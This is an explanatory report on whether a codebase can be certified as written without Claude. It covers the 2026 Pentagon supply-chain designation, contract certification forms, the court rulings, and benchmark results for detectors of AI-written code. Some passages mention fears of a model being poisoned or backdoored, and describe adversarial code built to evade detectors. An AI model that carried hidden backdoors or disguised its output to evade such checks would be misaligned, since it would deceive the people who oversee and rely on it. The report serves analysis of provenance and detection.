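# Can anyone certify that a codebase was written without a particular AI model?

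## What would it mean to certify that a codebase was written without a given AI model?

Software provenance is the record of where a piece of code came from and how it was produced. For most of programming's history, it covered which people and companies wrote the code, who changed it later, and the code's licence. Large language models, which generate text and code from written instructions, are now another possible author. In 2026 the identity of that author began to matter legally in the United States. In March the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, designated Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a supply chain risk. Some defence contractors have since had to certify in writing that they do not use Claude in their defence work. A federal appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label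 on Anthropic*). Separately, some open source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse, refuse all AI-written contributions.

Some of these declarations cover only the tools that run in a product today. Others include an origin claim, a statement about which person or model wrote the code. An origin claim that a given model had no part in the work is also a negative claim. Whether anyone can check it depends on what the wording covers, which in turn depends on how programmers put software together.

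### How software comes together

A codebase is all the source code of a product, including the outside packages it uses. Programmers keep their own part in a repository, where a version control program such as Git records the history of the files. Each saved change, called a commit, contains the altered lines with a name, a date and a short message. To add commits to a joint project on GitHub, a large site for sharing code, a programmer usually opens a pull request, a proposal that others review before someone merges it. A build then turns the source code into the program that the customer runs. Many customers receive only that program and never see the history.

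The outside packages are dependencies, and they often need packages of their own. These are transitive dependencies of the product, and its programmers may never have heard of them. Of the 947 commercial codebases behind Black Duck's *2026 OSSRA Report* (2026), 98% contained open source code, and the average application had 1,180 open source components. Black Duck sells codebase audits, often to companies about to buy another company, so the sample is not random. Its auditors found 84% of the components through automated checks, mainly by reading the lists used by package managers (the programs that fetch dependencies). The other 16% had come in by other routes, such as copied snippets and prebuilt binary files, and took closer analysis to find.

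### Where AI models enter the work

Older coding assistants complete the line or block a programmer is typing, while a coding agent takes on a whole task. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model with access to tools, running in a loop in which the model proposes an action, such as running the compiler or the tests, receives the result as new input, and continues until the task counts as complete. A developer may steer throughout or only set the goal and read the outcome.

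Most professional developers now use coding agents. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, conducted between May and July 2026, in which 90% used agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, was used by 39% of developers worldwide and 47% in the United States. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), based on the same survey, reports that developers attributed an average of about 47% of their previous month's work code to agents alone, 38% to themselves with some AI help and 27% to themselves alone. (The shares add up to more than 100% because respondents picked ranges and JetBrains averaged the midpoints.) These are self-reports to a company that sells programming tools, but rounding is unlikely to explain why one in five respondents reported writing no code without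 AI help.

Models also do much work that never appears as a line in the product. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 61% of developers who work with AI used it for debugging, nearly as many as the 67% who used it to generate code in familiar areas. According to *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), agents most often support documentation, dependency management and testing. Models also review code, including code by other models. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified about 2.8 million pull requests that agents had written on GitHub. At least 248,641 of them received an AI review, and in 45,269 cases the reviewing AI came from a different company than the agent that wrote the code, or was at least a different product.

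The difference between a product and a model further complicates certification. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb sorted their data by product and caution that the groups may not match the underlying models. For instance, a developer can run Anthropic's agent inside JetBrains' editor. "We do not use Claude Code" is therefore a narrower statement than "we do not use Claude".

### Six meanings of "without model X"

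Let X stand for the model in question. A certificate that a codebase is "without X" could mean any of the following, in rough order of how far each reaches from the running product:

1. X does not run inside the product.
2. Nobody used X on this contract.
3. X wrote none of the delivered lines.
4. X did not edit, test or review those lines.
5. X touched no dependency.
6. No model that learned from X's output took part.

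Some companies already fall between these levels. In Washington Technology's *Vendors struggle to navigate the Anthropic ban's fallout* (2026), an executive at the software company Labrynth said that none of its products on the market use Claude, but that losing Claude as a programming tool was a serious worry. Another industry source described companies that might use Anthropic's models only to test a product's security or review its code. A product's dependencies may also have been written with help from the model. ACT, a trade group for small technology companies that backs Anthropic in court, describes a contractor's developer who pulls in more than 800 open source packages and cannot know which of them the maintainers debugged or documented with Claude Code.

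The order is only rough, because some of the meanings can each be true without the other. Suppose a company used X to write a module for a commercial customer two years ago and now delivers that module to the government under a contract. Nobody used X on the contract, yet X wrote some of the delivered lines. If instead an engineer on the contract asks X to explain an error message and then fixes the fault alone, X was used on the contract but wrote none of the delivered lines.

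A small function makes the differences concrete. An engineer working on the contract asks X for code that averages a list of sensor readings and skips the missing ones. X produces this draft:

```python
def mean_reading(values):
    valid = [v for v in values if v is not None]
    return sum(valid) / len(valid)
```

The engineer wants to avoid building a second list in memory and rewrites the function as a loop. Another model, Y, then writes tests. One of them passes in an empty list, and the function crashes because it divides by zero. The engineer repairs the last line and delivers this:

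```python
def mean_reading(values):
    total = 0
    count = 0
    for v in values:
        if v is not None:
            total += v
            count += 1
    return total / count if count else None
```

| Meaning of "without X" | Does it hold? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| X does not run inside the product | Yes | The function does arithmetic and calls no model |
| Nobody used X on this contract | No | X wrote the draft |
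| X wrote none of the delivered lines | No, by one line | The opening line is X's, word for word |
| X did not edit, test or review those lines | Yes | Y wrote the tests and the engineer made the edits |
| X touched no dependency | Yes for the function, unknown for the product | The function needs no outside package, but the rest of the product may need hundreds |
| No model that learned from X's output took part | Unknown | It depends on Y's training data |

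If the engineer had renamed the function, X would have written none of the delivered lines, but the idea of skipping missing values this way might still have come from X. It is harder to tell whether Y's training data included code written by X. Coding models learn partly from public code, which now includes a lot of code written by other models, so even Y's maker may be unable to rule this out.

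If the engineer had used X instead of Y for the tests, and the same test had exposed the same fault, the delivered file would be identical, but the claim that X did not test it would be false. No examination of the file could show which model the engineer used for the tests.

### Signing and verifying

A certificate is a signed statement of fact on which someone else relies, whether or not anyone has checked it. The forms now reaching defence contractors vary in how much checking they involve. *DoW’s Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes some with a plain checkbox for "does" or "does not" use Anthropic's products. A company can tick that box without checking anything. Other forms, which large contractors wrote for their own suppliers, let the signer certify a verified absence of those products after a full audit of internal systems and of vendors further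 down the chain. Mayer Brown advises contractors not to certify more than they have verified.

A signed certificate has some value even if nobody checks it, because it makes a named person or company answerable, and the prospect of a penalty gives the signer a reason to ask around before signing. But the reader learns only what the signer believes, and managers can be badly informed about the tools their developers use. Among companies that forbid AI coding assistants, 71% acknowledged to Black Duck that developers use them anyway. That figure counts companies rather than developers and isn't specific to any one model, but it suggests that a written ban is not a good enough reason to sign.

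Verification needs evidence that someone other than the signer can examine. Some of that evidence may be an attestation, which is a record of how the software was made, signed by a person or a machine. For example, a build server can digitally sign a list of the tools it ran. Others can then check which server issued the list and that nobody has altered it since. The list doesn't show what happened elsewhere, such as whether a developer copied a chatbot's answer from a private laptop.

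### Why a missing trace proves little

One good trace is enough to establish that someone used X. Claude Code can add a line to a pull request naming Claude as co-author, and Selvanayagam and Ghaleb accept that line as strong evidence. But they set aside 38% of their 4.6 million candidate pull requests, nearly always because the only sign of an agent was the name of a branch (a separate line of work in the repository), which users can choose themselves.

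Finding no trace of a model doesn't show that the code was written without it. Milanese and colleagues sorted 114,134 pull requests into 18,375 with traces of a coding agent and 95,759 without. They describe the larger group as "primarily rather than exclusively" human-written, since an agent may have helped without leaving a trace. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb make the same reservation about reviews. One of ACT's cases is a two-person startup that writes all its tests with Claude Code, though nothing in the product it ships identifies the tool.

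Strictly speaking, a clean search is weak evidence of non-use, and how weak depends on how often use goes unrecorded. Let *p* be the probability, before any search, that a developer used X, and *m* the probability that such use leaves no trace. If false traces never occur, the probability that the developer used X in spite of a clean search is

*pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*).

If *p* is 0.47, the share of US developers who told JetBrains they use Claude Code at work, and half of all use leaves no trace, a clean search lowers the probability that a developer used X only to 31%. If one use in twenty leaves no trace, the probability falls to about 4%. But a codebase has many authors. With 100 of them, each independently at 4%, the chance that none used X is little more than 1%. This calculation understates the chance for a single firm, because colleagues under one company's rules are not independent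 of each other. It is more accurate for the scattered maintainers of open source packages.

The probability reaches zero only when *m* is zero, which means that any use of the model leaves a trace the search would find. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model's maker puts into its output so that others can recognise it. Watermarking would bring *m* close to zero if it were universal and the watermark survived editing. Complete records from a workplace where nobody has access to an unrecorded model would also bring *m* close to zero.

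### How to measure a detector

When records are missing, a certifier has to rely on the code itself. A detector is a program that estimates whether a machine or a person wrote a piece of code. Its false positive rate is the share of human-written samples that it wrongly flags, so 50 flags among 1,000 human-written files is a rate of 5%. Its false negative rate is the share of machine-written samples that it misses, so 200 misses among 1,000 machine-written files is a rate of 20%. Even a low false positive rate can produce many wrong flags in a large codebase. The median codebase in Black Duck's audits had 21,672 files, so a detector with a 5% false positive rate would flag about 1,080 of them even if people had written every one.

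Many papers summarize a detector's performance as macro F1, a score from 0 to 1. For each class, such as "human" or "machine", precision is the share of samples given that label that belong to the class, and recall is the share of samples in the class that get the label. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro F1 is the average of the classes' F1 scores, counting rare and common classes equally. If 90 files out of 100 are human-written and a detector labels all 100 "human", its accuracy is 90% but its macro F1 is only 0.47.

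A detector's scores also depend on the code it is tested on. Code is out-of-distribution for a detector when it is unlike the detector's training data, as Rust code would be for a detector trained only on Python.

A certificate about X requires more than determining whether a machine wrote the code, because the machine may have been another model. Deciding which model wrote a piece of code is called model attribution, and its difficulty depends on whether the true author is known to be among the candidates. In a closed set it is, as when a researcher generates code with five models and has a program sort the files by model. An ordinary codebase is an open set, where the author may not be among the candidates. For example, a stranger who publishes a package may have used X, a model nobody thought to list, or no model at all.

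## Who asks for such certificates, and what must the signer declare?

In the case of Claude, the US Department of War and its suppliers demand these certificates. The demands grew out of a contract dispute. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

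On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth then announced on X that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, that would have stopped a defence contractor from using Claude even in its civilian business. The government later conceded in court that no statute supported such a ban. The certificates rest on two narrower determinations that Hegseth made on 3 March, each under a different law.

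### Two laws and a memo

Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from purchases for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, commanding forces or weapons. It may not cover a programmer's coding assistant, because the regulations leave out equipment that a contractor acquires "incidental to a contract". A tool that a company bought for its own staff would probably fall outside the law unless the contract called for its use.

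Section 4713 of Title 41 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), and it covers more articles than section 3252 does. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), it covers information technology generally, and any software or service with "embedded or incidental information technology". The Department applied its section 4713 determination to all its procurements. The difference matters because a court has since struck down the section 3252 designation, while the section 4713 designation remains in force.

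A few days later the Department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, issued a memo giving the Department 180 days, until early September, to remove Anthropic's products from its systems. (The California court dates the memo 5 March, other accounts 6 March.) It also told officials to write the restriction into all current and future contracts. The terms for companies appear in Industry Trade Associations (2026), a court brief that TechNet and three other technology groups filed in support of Anthropic. Contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors, and contractors had to confirm full compliance in writing within 180 days. Only the chief information officer could grant an exemption, which had to be temporary and for "rare and extraordinary circumstances", and the requesting office had to show that no viable alternative existed. The groups wrote that, in practice, the Department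 was pressing their members to start complying within days or weeks.

### What the contract clause covers

A contractor's duties under FASCSA come from FAR 52.204-30, a standard clause in nearly all federal contracts. Contractors must pass the clause on to their subcontractors. At least every three months, a contractor must check a government website for new exclusion orders. If an order might affect its supply chain, the contractor must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it provided an excluded product to the government or used one during the contract. If it did, it has three business days to report it and ten to report how it will correct the problem.

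Because the clause mentions use during the contract, it covers much more than the running product. The first of the six meanings of "without model X", that the model does not run inside the product, rules out delivering software that calls Claude. The second, that nobody used the model on this contract, rules out using Claude to do the work. A company that truthfully denies doing either also implicitly makes a claim about the code's origin, because if nobody used Claude on the contract, Claude did not write, edit or test any code under it.

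But that denial says nothing about older code, such as a module that Claude wrote for a commercial customer before the contract began.

The clause could be read more widely, because it also covers products that the excluded company "produced or provided". If code written by Claude counts as something Anthropic produced, a contractor would have to report delivering it, however old it was. That reading is strained for code that a contractor's own developer requested, selected and edited, but a cautious lawyer could not rule it out without official guidance on code that Claude had already written.

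In April the Industry Trade Associations said their members had no clear guidance on products that already contained Claude-assisted work. Mayer Brown's July account of the requests reaching contractors mentions no such guidance either. It advises a company that finds a directive unclear to confirm the scope and legal basis with the contracting officer or prime contractor before making any irreversible change.

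### What the forms say

By July 2026, contracting officers, program offices and prime contractors (the companies that deal with the government directly and hire subcontractors) were requesting these certificates. Mayer Brown found that the wording of the requests differed between agencies and even between offices of the same agency. Some requests concerned contracts that did not contain the relevant clause.

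Even some of the plain checkbox forms the law firm saw were worded so that a contractor could arguably tick either box. Longer questionnaires, typically from prime contractors to their subcontractors, often ended with a certification of accuracy that cited the False Statements Act, so a careless answer could have legal consequences. The forms that prime contractors drafted themselves let a subcontractor either certify that it had verified the absence of Anthropic's products or disclose that it used them and attach a plan to remove them all by a fixed date. A company with several customers might receive several different forms in the same week.

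The table paraphrases the statements that Mayer Brown describes and matches them to the six meanings.

| Statement | Closest meaning of "without Claude" | Is it an origin claim? |
|---|---|---|
| We do not use Anthropic's products in performing this contract | 2: nobody used it on this contract | By implication, if the statement covers the whole contract and not just today |
| Anthropic's products are not present on systems for Department work | 1, and part of 2 | No, present use |
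| No deliverable is powered by or integrated with Anthropic's technology | 1: it does not run inside the product | No, present use |
| No subcontractor or lower-tier vendor uses Anthropic in delivering our solution | 2, extended to other companies | By implication, for the vendors' work on the contract |
| We have no plans to adopt Anthropic's products | None | No, future use |
| An audit of our systems and vendors has verified that Anthropic's products are absent | Wider than 2 in covering the whole company, narrower in covering only the present | No, present use |
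| We can fully remove the use we have identified | Unclear | Only if "use" includes code that Claude wrote |

None of these statements mentions who wrote the code. Those that relate to its origin do so through the word "use", so the tense of that verb matters. A company that cancels its Claude subscription on Monday can truthfully say on Tuesday that it "does not use" Claude, even though the code Claude wrote for the contract is still there. The contract clause is stricter because it covers anything the contractor used while performing the contract.

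The vendor question comes closest to the fifth meaning, that the model touched no dependency. But a vendor is normally a company under contract, which the customer can ask. The volunteer maintainer of an open source package has no contract with the people who download it and would not ordinarily count as a vendor. A form that requires Claude to be absent from "sub-tier vendors" therefore probably doesn't cover most of the packages in a typical product, though signers have to work this out for themselves.

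Mayer Brown advises contractors to keep their answers narrower than the wording of some of the forms. It recommends that they name the contract and the clause, list the Anthropic products they checked for and where they looked, and state their assumptions. It says they may also explain any use of Claude that they intend to continue outside their defence work.

### What the companies object to

The Industry Trade Associations describe Claude as part of the infrastructure their members use to build, test and deliver products. Companies use it to write code for other applications, look for vulnerabilities and test whether a product meets government-required security certifications. The groups write that nobody can cleanly extract Claude's code once it is in a product, and that "in many instances" a contractor cannot readily tell whether Claude wrote a given line. They expect that replacing Claude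 would take at least six months in some cases.

The brief names no affected company and gives no figures for how often contractors cannot tell. Its sponsors have a direct interest, because their members include defence contractors and AI developers. But the claim about code is plausible on technical grounds alone. The Association for Competitive Technology's *Amicus Brief of ACT in Support of Summary Judgment* (2026) makes the same point more simply, stating that code from Claude Code and code from a human programmer are both plain text.

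ACT based its examples on discussions with its members. It calls them common scenarios, and they are not documented cases. They are most useful for testing what the contract clause covers. The startup that wrote its tests with Claude Code may never deliver those tests to the customer, but if it wrote them while performing a defence contract, it used Claude on the contract. An engineer on such a contract who pastes a faulty function into Claude, asks what is wrong and then writes the repair herself has also used Claude, even though she delivers nothing it wrote. Both would have use to report and could know that they did.

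In ACT's other examples, someone other than the contractor used the model, as the maintainers of the 800 open source packages may have done. A hobbyist used Claude Code six months ago to speed up the query parser of a popular database library. A software vendor used it to rebuild the interface of its project management tool, which a supplier to a prime contractor now runs. In each case the contractor used a package or a service, which on an ordinary reading of the clause isn't the same as using Claude. The contractor also has no practical way to find out whether Claude was used. ACT says the supplier has no right under its contract to know how the vendor built the tool, and that no technical tool exists for finding out.

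The objection is therefore much stronger against some certificates than others. ACT accepts that a small developer could plausibly stop using Claude in its own defence work, but calls it implausible that the developer could know whether other people had used Claude to write the tools it depends on. Signing for its own staff during one contract is burdensome but possible for a company. It becomes impossible only if "use" extends to everything upstream.

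### The government's account

In court, the government has described its ban more narrowly than some of the forms do. It told the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears challenges under FASCSA, that the designation only bars the use of Anthropic's software in performing Department contracts. According to Mayer Brown, the government has also acknowledged that companies may keep using Claude commercially outside covered defence work. ACT reports that government counsel also said Hegseth's statement about "any commercial activity" does not in itself impose obligations.

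By that account, a contractor may use Claude to write commercial software as long as it doesn't use Claude for defence software. The trade groups reply that the Department appears in practice to apply the ban more broadly, to all of Anthropic's present and future defence work. They had some reason not to rely on assurances, because at a hearing in March government counsel declined to agree to an injunction against the "commercial activity" ban and said that the Department "will take action as needed". Hegseth had still not withdrawn that ban by late August.

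Under Secretary of War Emil Michael gave the government's reasons for excluding Anthropic in a four-page memo. He wrote that AI models are especially open to manipulation, that a hostile supplier could disable or alter a model during military operations, and that the Department would be running "a black box" with possible hidden biases or backdoors. In later filings the government shifted its focus from remote interference to the risk that Anthropic would "poison" an updated version before delivering it. It argued that Anthropic might quietly build its own moral and policy judgments into the model, whatever the contract said.

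A military that depends on a model it cannot fully inspect has good reason to care who controls the next version. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a supplier's power to withhold, alter or set conditions on critical technology is an operational risk even if the supplier never intends sabotage. The institute, which filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, also holds that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials who answer to the President and the public.

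These arguments support keeping Claude out of systems that call it while they run, but they give much weaker support for banning code it has already written. A function that Claude wrote last year runs without Claude, and Anthropic can't switch it off, update it or attach new conditions to it. Only the poisoning argument also applies to existing code, since a model that someone had tampered with could write code with hidden flaws. A reviewer could look for those flaws in the code without knowing which model wrote it.

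### Two courts, two results

Anthropic challenged the two designations in two courts on 9 March, because each law has its own route for review. The federal district court in San Francisco heard the challenge to the section 3252 designation. Judge Rita Lin suspended that designation on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond before the designation.

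She also found that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. She read this as covering covert acts, not open disagreement over contract terms. By then the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Her ruling leaves the Department free to buy its AI elsewhere.

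The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California did not settle what a contractor must do about code written by Claude, but its account of the facts distinguishes products that integrate Claude from products that companies created with Anthropic's technology "to various degrees". The court also quotes the trade groups' complaint about the lack of guidance on Claude-assisted work as evidence of the harm the government's actions had caused in the industry.

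In the FASCSA case, the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in wartime procurement, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case summary with the docket. This designation was therefore fully in effect when the Department's 180-day deadline passed in early September.

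In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion of Claude from the Department's supply chain. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority found ample support for the Department's view that integrating Claude into its information systems was a security risk, whether the work was done "by the Department or its contractors". Contractors' work therefore counts. But the passage is about Claude as part of a system, so it fits the first meaning of "without Claude" better than it fits a claim about who wrote the code.

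Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing by the same three judges or by the full court. It argues that the majority's rule gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors with no evidence of hostility or bad motive, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. It also argues that the Secretary skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own words suggest that the law was aimed at other threats.

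The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. His evidence is thin: three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Until the court acts, contractors have to treat the FASCSA designation and its clause as binding, regardless of what happened in California.

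### Rules against other makers

Other American rules also single out a company, but they mostly restrict its products rather than code written with them. ACT compares the Claude case with the measures that Congress began in 2018 against a maker of communications equipment. Those measures took years and included several rounds of public comment. They were easier to comply with in one respect, because a contractor can find a piece of equipment, identify its maker and remove it.

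Limits on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of AI models, are closer to the Claude case. In early 2025 Texas, New York and Virginia barred its app from government devices. An administrator can check compliance by looking at a device's installed apps and the services it contacts. A rule about installed apps would not cover a program on the same device whose author had used DeepSeek to write half of it. Explicit rules about authorship come from open source projects that refuse AI-written contributions, and those bans cover AI models in general, not one company's.

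## Can a detector tell AI-written code from human-written code?

A project that refuses all AI-written code only needs to know whether a person or a machine wrote a contribution. A contractor certifying that it did not use Claude would also benefit from a reliable "human" verdict on every line, because code that no model wrote cannot be Claude's. The main evidence on how reliable such verdicts are comes from papers by entrants in SemEval-2026 Task 13, a public competition in which 81 teams entered detectors.

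### Two ways to build a detector

One kind of detector measures how predictable a text is to a language model. A model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and usually picks one of the most likely. The detector runs a model over a finished text, looks up the probability of each token in it, and averages the logarithms of those probabilities. If three successive tokens had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the average, using natural logarithms, would be −0.34. If the last token had a probability of 0.01 instead, the average would be −1.64. People choose unlikely tokens more often than models do, so a score close to zero suggests that a model wrote the text.

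But some subjects are more predictable than others, whoever writes about them. Fast-DetectGPT, which Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026), in *AICD Bench*, tried on code, corrects for this by comparing the text with alternatives that a model might have written in its place:

*d* = (log *p* − *μ*) / *σ*

Here log *p* is the log probability of the text, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the log probabilities of the alternatives. A large *d* means the text is more predictable than a typical alternative. This method needs no labelled samples, but someone still has to choose the score above which a text counts as machine-written.

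The other kind of detector is a classifier trained on samples that people have already labelled "human" or "machine". Ispas and Nisioi (2026), in *Archaeology at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, built theirs on CodeBERT, a model with 125 million parameters that had already learned from code in six programming languages. CodeBERT converts a snippet into a list of numbers, *h*, that summarises it. A final layer multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability that a machine wrote the snippet:

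*P*(machine) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

Over many thousands of samples, a training program compares this probability with the correct label and adjusts the weights *w*, the constant *b* and CodeBERT itself to reduce the error. CodeBERT can only read a short passage at once, so Ispas and Nisioi cut longer code into overlapping chunks of 900 characters, scored each chunk and combined the scores. The last step is to choose a threshold, the probability above which the detector flags the code.

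Other teams changed parts of this method. Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken (2026), in *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, asked a large language model whether a piece of code was machine-generated and trained it to answer with a single token, 0 or 1. Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, mostly used simple measurements, such as the share of lines that are comments (notes for human readers that the computer ignores).

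### Why code is harder than prose

Yotkova and colleagues point out that syntax and meaning constrain code so tightly that they can hide differences in style. A Python programmer who wants to repeat something ten times will nearly always write `for i in range(10)`, and so will a model. This is a particular problem for detectors that measure predictability, because human-written code is predictable too. Chauhan and Nur (2026) note in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* that such methods were mostly meant for natural language and perform worse on source code because its syntax is so regular.

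Many teams also run a formatter, a program that rewrites spacing and line breaks to a single standard, which removes layout habits that might have distinguished a person from a machine. There are also few sensible ways to write a short function. Most programmers would average a list of sensor readings in much the same way, using a sum and a count. When Chauhan and Nur cut their detector's input from 512 tokens to 64, its macro F1 score fell from 0.993 to 0.946, even on familiar kinds of code.

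Much of the remaining evidence is in the comments. Yotkova and colleagues started with about 30 measurements and kept two for their final system, the share of comment lines and the share of verbs among the words in comments. The best method in *Detecting Machine-Generated Code in Multiple Programming Languages and Domains* (Khamitov, 2026), a master's thesis on the same competition, also relied on comments. Comments are a fragile basis for a certificate because anyone can delete or rewrite them without changing what the program does.

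Two mistakes by Chauhan and Nur's detector show how superficial the clues can be. It labeled a human-written function as AI-written, apparently because the function was short and uncommented. Its whole body was `return sorted(arr)[:n//2]`. The detector also labeled a function by OpenAI's GPT-4 as human-written. That function had chatty comments that resembled a human tutorial.

In about 5,000 of the competition's 500,000 training samples, Yotkova and colleagues found the name of the programming language alone on a line above the code, a leftover from how chatbots format their answers. Flagging only those samples as AI-written gave a macro F1 score 0.05 higher than labeling every sample human-written. A programmer would have to delete such a line before the program would run, so this clue is less useful for auditing working software than it was in the competition.

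### How the competition worked

SemEval is an annual workshop where teams compete on shared language-processing problems. *SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026), the organisers' overview, describes three subtasks. In Subtask A, 81 teams tried to tell whether a person or a machine wrote a snippet of code. In Subtask B, teams tried to identify which family of models a snippet came from, and Subtask C added mixed and disguised code.

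For Subtask A the organisers supplied 500,000 training samples, of which 457,306 were in Python and the rest in C++ or Java. All of them were algorithmic code, the kind that solves a self-contained puzzle. Another 100,000 samples of the same kind served for validation, meaning that teams could check their detectors on them during development. The final test had 500,000 samples and went well beyond the training data:

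| | Algorithmic code | Research and production code |
|---|---|---|
| C++, Python, Java | Familiar | New kind of code |
| Go, PHP, C#, C, JavaScript | New languages | New languages and new kind of code |

An auditor would be in a similar position, having to run a detector on whatever code the contractor had written. Teams could see the correct answers for only a sample of 1,000 from the test set. Khamitov reports that people wrote 77.7% of that sample, compared with 47.7% of the training data.

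### What happened on unfamiliar code

Almost every detector looked excellent until it met new languages and new kinds of code.

| Detector | Macro F1, familiar data | Macro F1, final test | Rank among 81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chauhan and Nur | 0.993 | 0.845 | Not given |
| Berdichevsky and colleagues, largest model | 0.996 | 0.789 | Not given |
| Ispas and Nisioi | Not given | 0.737 | 6th |
| Skurla and colleagues | Not given | 0.698 | 10th |
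| Organisers' baseline (CodeBERT) | Not given | 0.305 | None |

Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026) built the tenth-placed system. Their paper, *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, gives the score for random guessing as 0.5, so the organisers' baseline did worse than chance. Berdichevsky and colleagues' official entry, a smaller model, scored 0.730.

The figure of 0.845 needs some caution. Chauhan and Nur report that their detector recognised 76.0% of the human-written samples and 93.8% of the machine-written ones. Those rates and the reported precision imply an accuracy of about 85%, but the paper gives 89%. Whichever accuracy is right, a 76% recognition rate for human-written code means that the detector wrongly flags the other 24%.

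Weaker systems' scores fell by more than half. Berdichevsky and colleagues' smallest tuned model fell from 0.991 to 0.450, and several of Khamitov's classifiers fell from above 0.94 to between 0.24 and 0.41. *Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (G, M and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that caught 88% of the machine-written code in the test, but only 22% of the code it flagged was machine-written. Flagging code at random would have been about as precise if the full test set, like the labelled sample, was 22.3% machine-written.

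Much of the problem is that detectors learn rules that hold only for their training data. Ispas and Nisioi found that machine-written code was usually longer than human-written code in Python but shorter in C++ and Java. A detector that learned from Python to treat long code as a sign of machine authorship would therefore be misled in C++ and Java. Their best detector misclassified 14% of the C++ and Java samples, 19% of the C samples and 20% of the JavaScript samples. Another misclassified 38% of the JavaScript samples.

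A detector's score also depends heavily on its threshold. Skurla and colleagues' best model scored 0.48 when it flagged all code with a probability above 0.5 of being machine-written, and 0.70 when it flagged only code it rated as certainly machine-written. An auditor facing a new codebase doesn't know which code is machine-written, so they can't check which threshold suits it.

The competition rules made detection harder than it needs to be. Khamitov notes that teams could not add their own training data, whereas a company selling a detector could train it on every common language. *AICD Bench*, by Orel and colleagues, reports that trained detectors reached F1 scores above 80% on CodeMirage, an earlier benchmark with ten languages, even when the code came from models not covered in their training data.

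Orel and colleagues built *AICD Bench* to be a harder test. It has about two million samples from 77 models, including reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. They conclude that detectors remain "far below practical usability", especially on unfamiliar, mixed or disguised code. They say they were not trying to build the best possible detector, so a specialised product might do better than the ones they tested.

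Even this benchmark leaves out the models that matter most to a defence contractor. Its 11 model families include those of OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek but not Anthropic's Claude, and its only OpenAI models are GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024. It also consists of separate samples of 6 to 300 lines, not whole projects. Chauhan and Nur say it is unknown how well their detector performs on production codebases, libraries and projects with many files.

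### Mixed and disguised code

Subtask C required detectors to sort code into four classes: human-written, machine-written, hybrid (partly written or completed by a model) and adversarial (written by a model to look human-written). *AICD Bench*, which uses the same classes, describes two ways to produce adversarial code: prompting a model to write in a human style, or training it further on pairs of human and machine solutions so that it learns to imitate the human ones.

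Skurla and colleagues came fifth of 32 teams with a macro F1 of 0.686, against 0.481 for the organisers' baseline and 0.25 for guessing. Kupfer, Hader and colleagues came sixth (*WWTC@UniA at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, 2026). Skurla and colleagues also tested their system on a related dataset, where hybrid code was the hardest class and was most often confused with fully machine-written code. That confusion would matter little to a project that bans all AI help, because both classes break the rule. Hybrid and adversarial samples labelled as human-written are the errors that matter for a certificate.

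The hybrid samples in *AICD Bench* are human code that a model has rewritten or completed. They do not include the reverse, in which an engineer rewrites a model's draft, so the benchmark does not directly measure how often detectors recognise such code. This may be the most important case for certificates, because an engineer who wants to hide the use of a model could rewrite its output.

### From one function to a whole codebase

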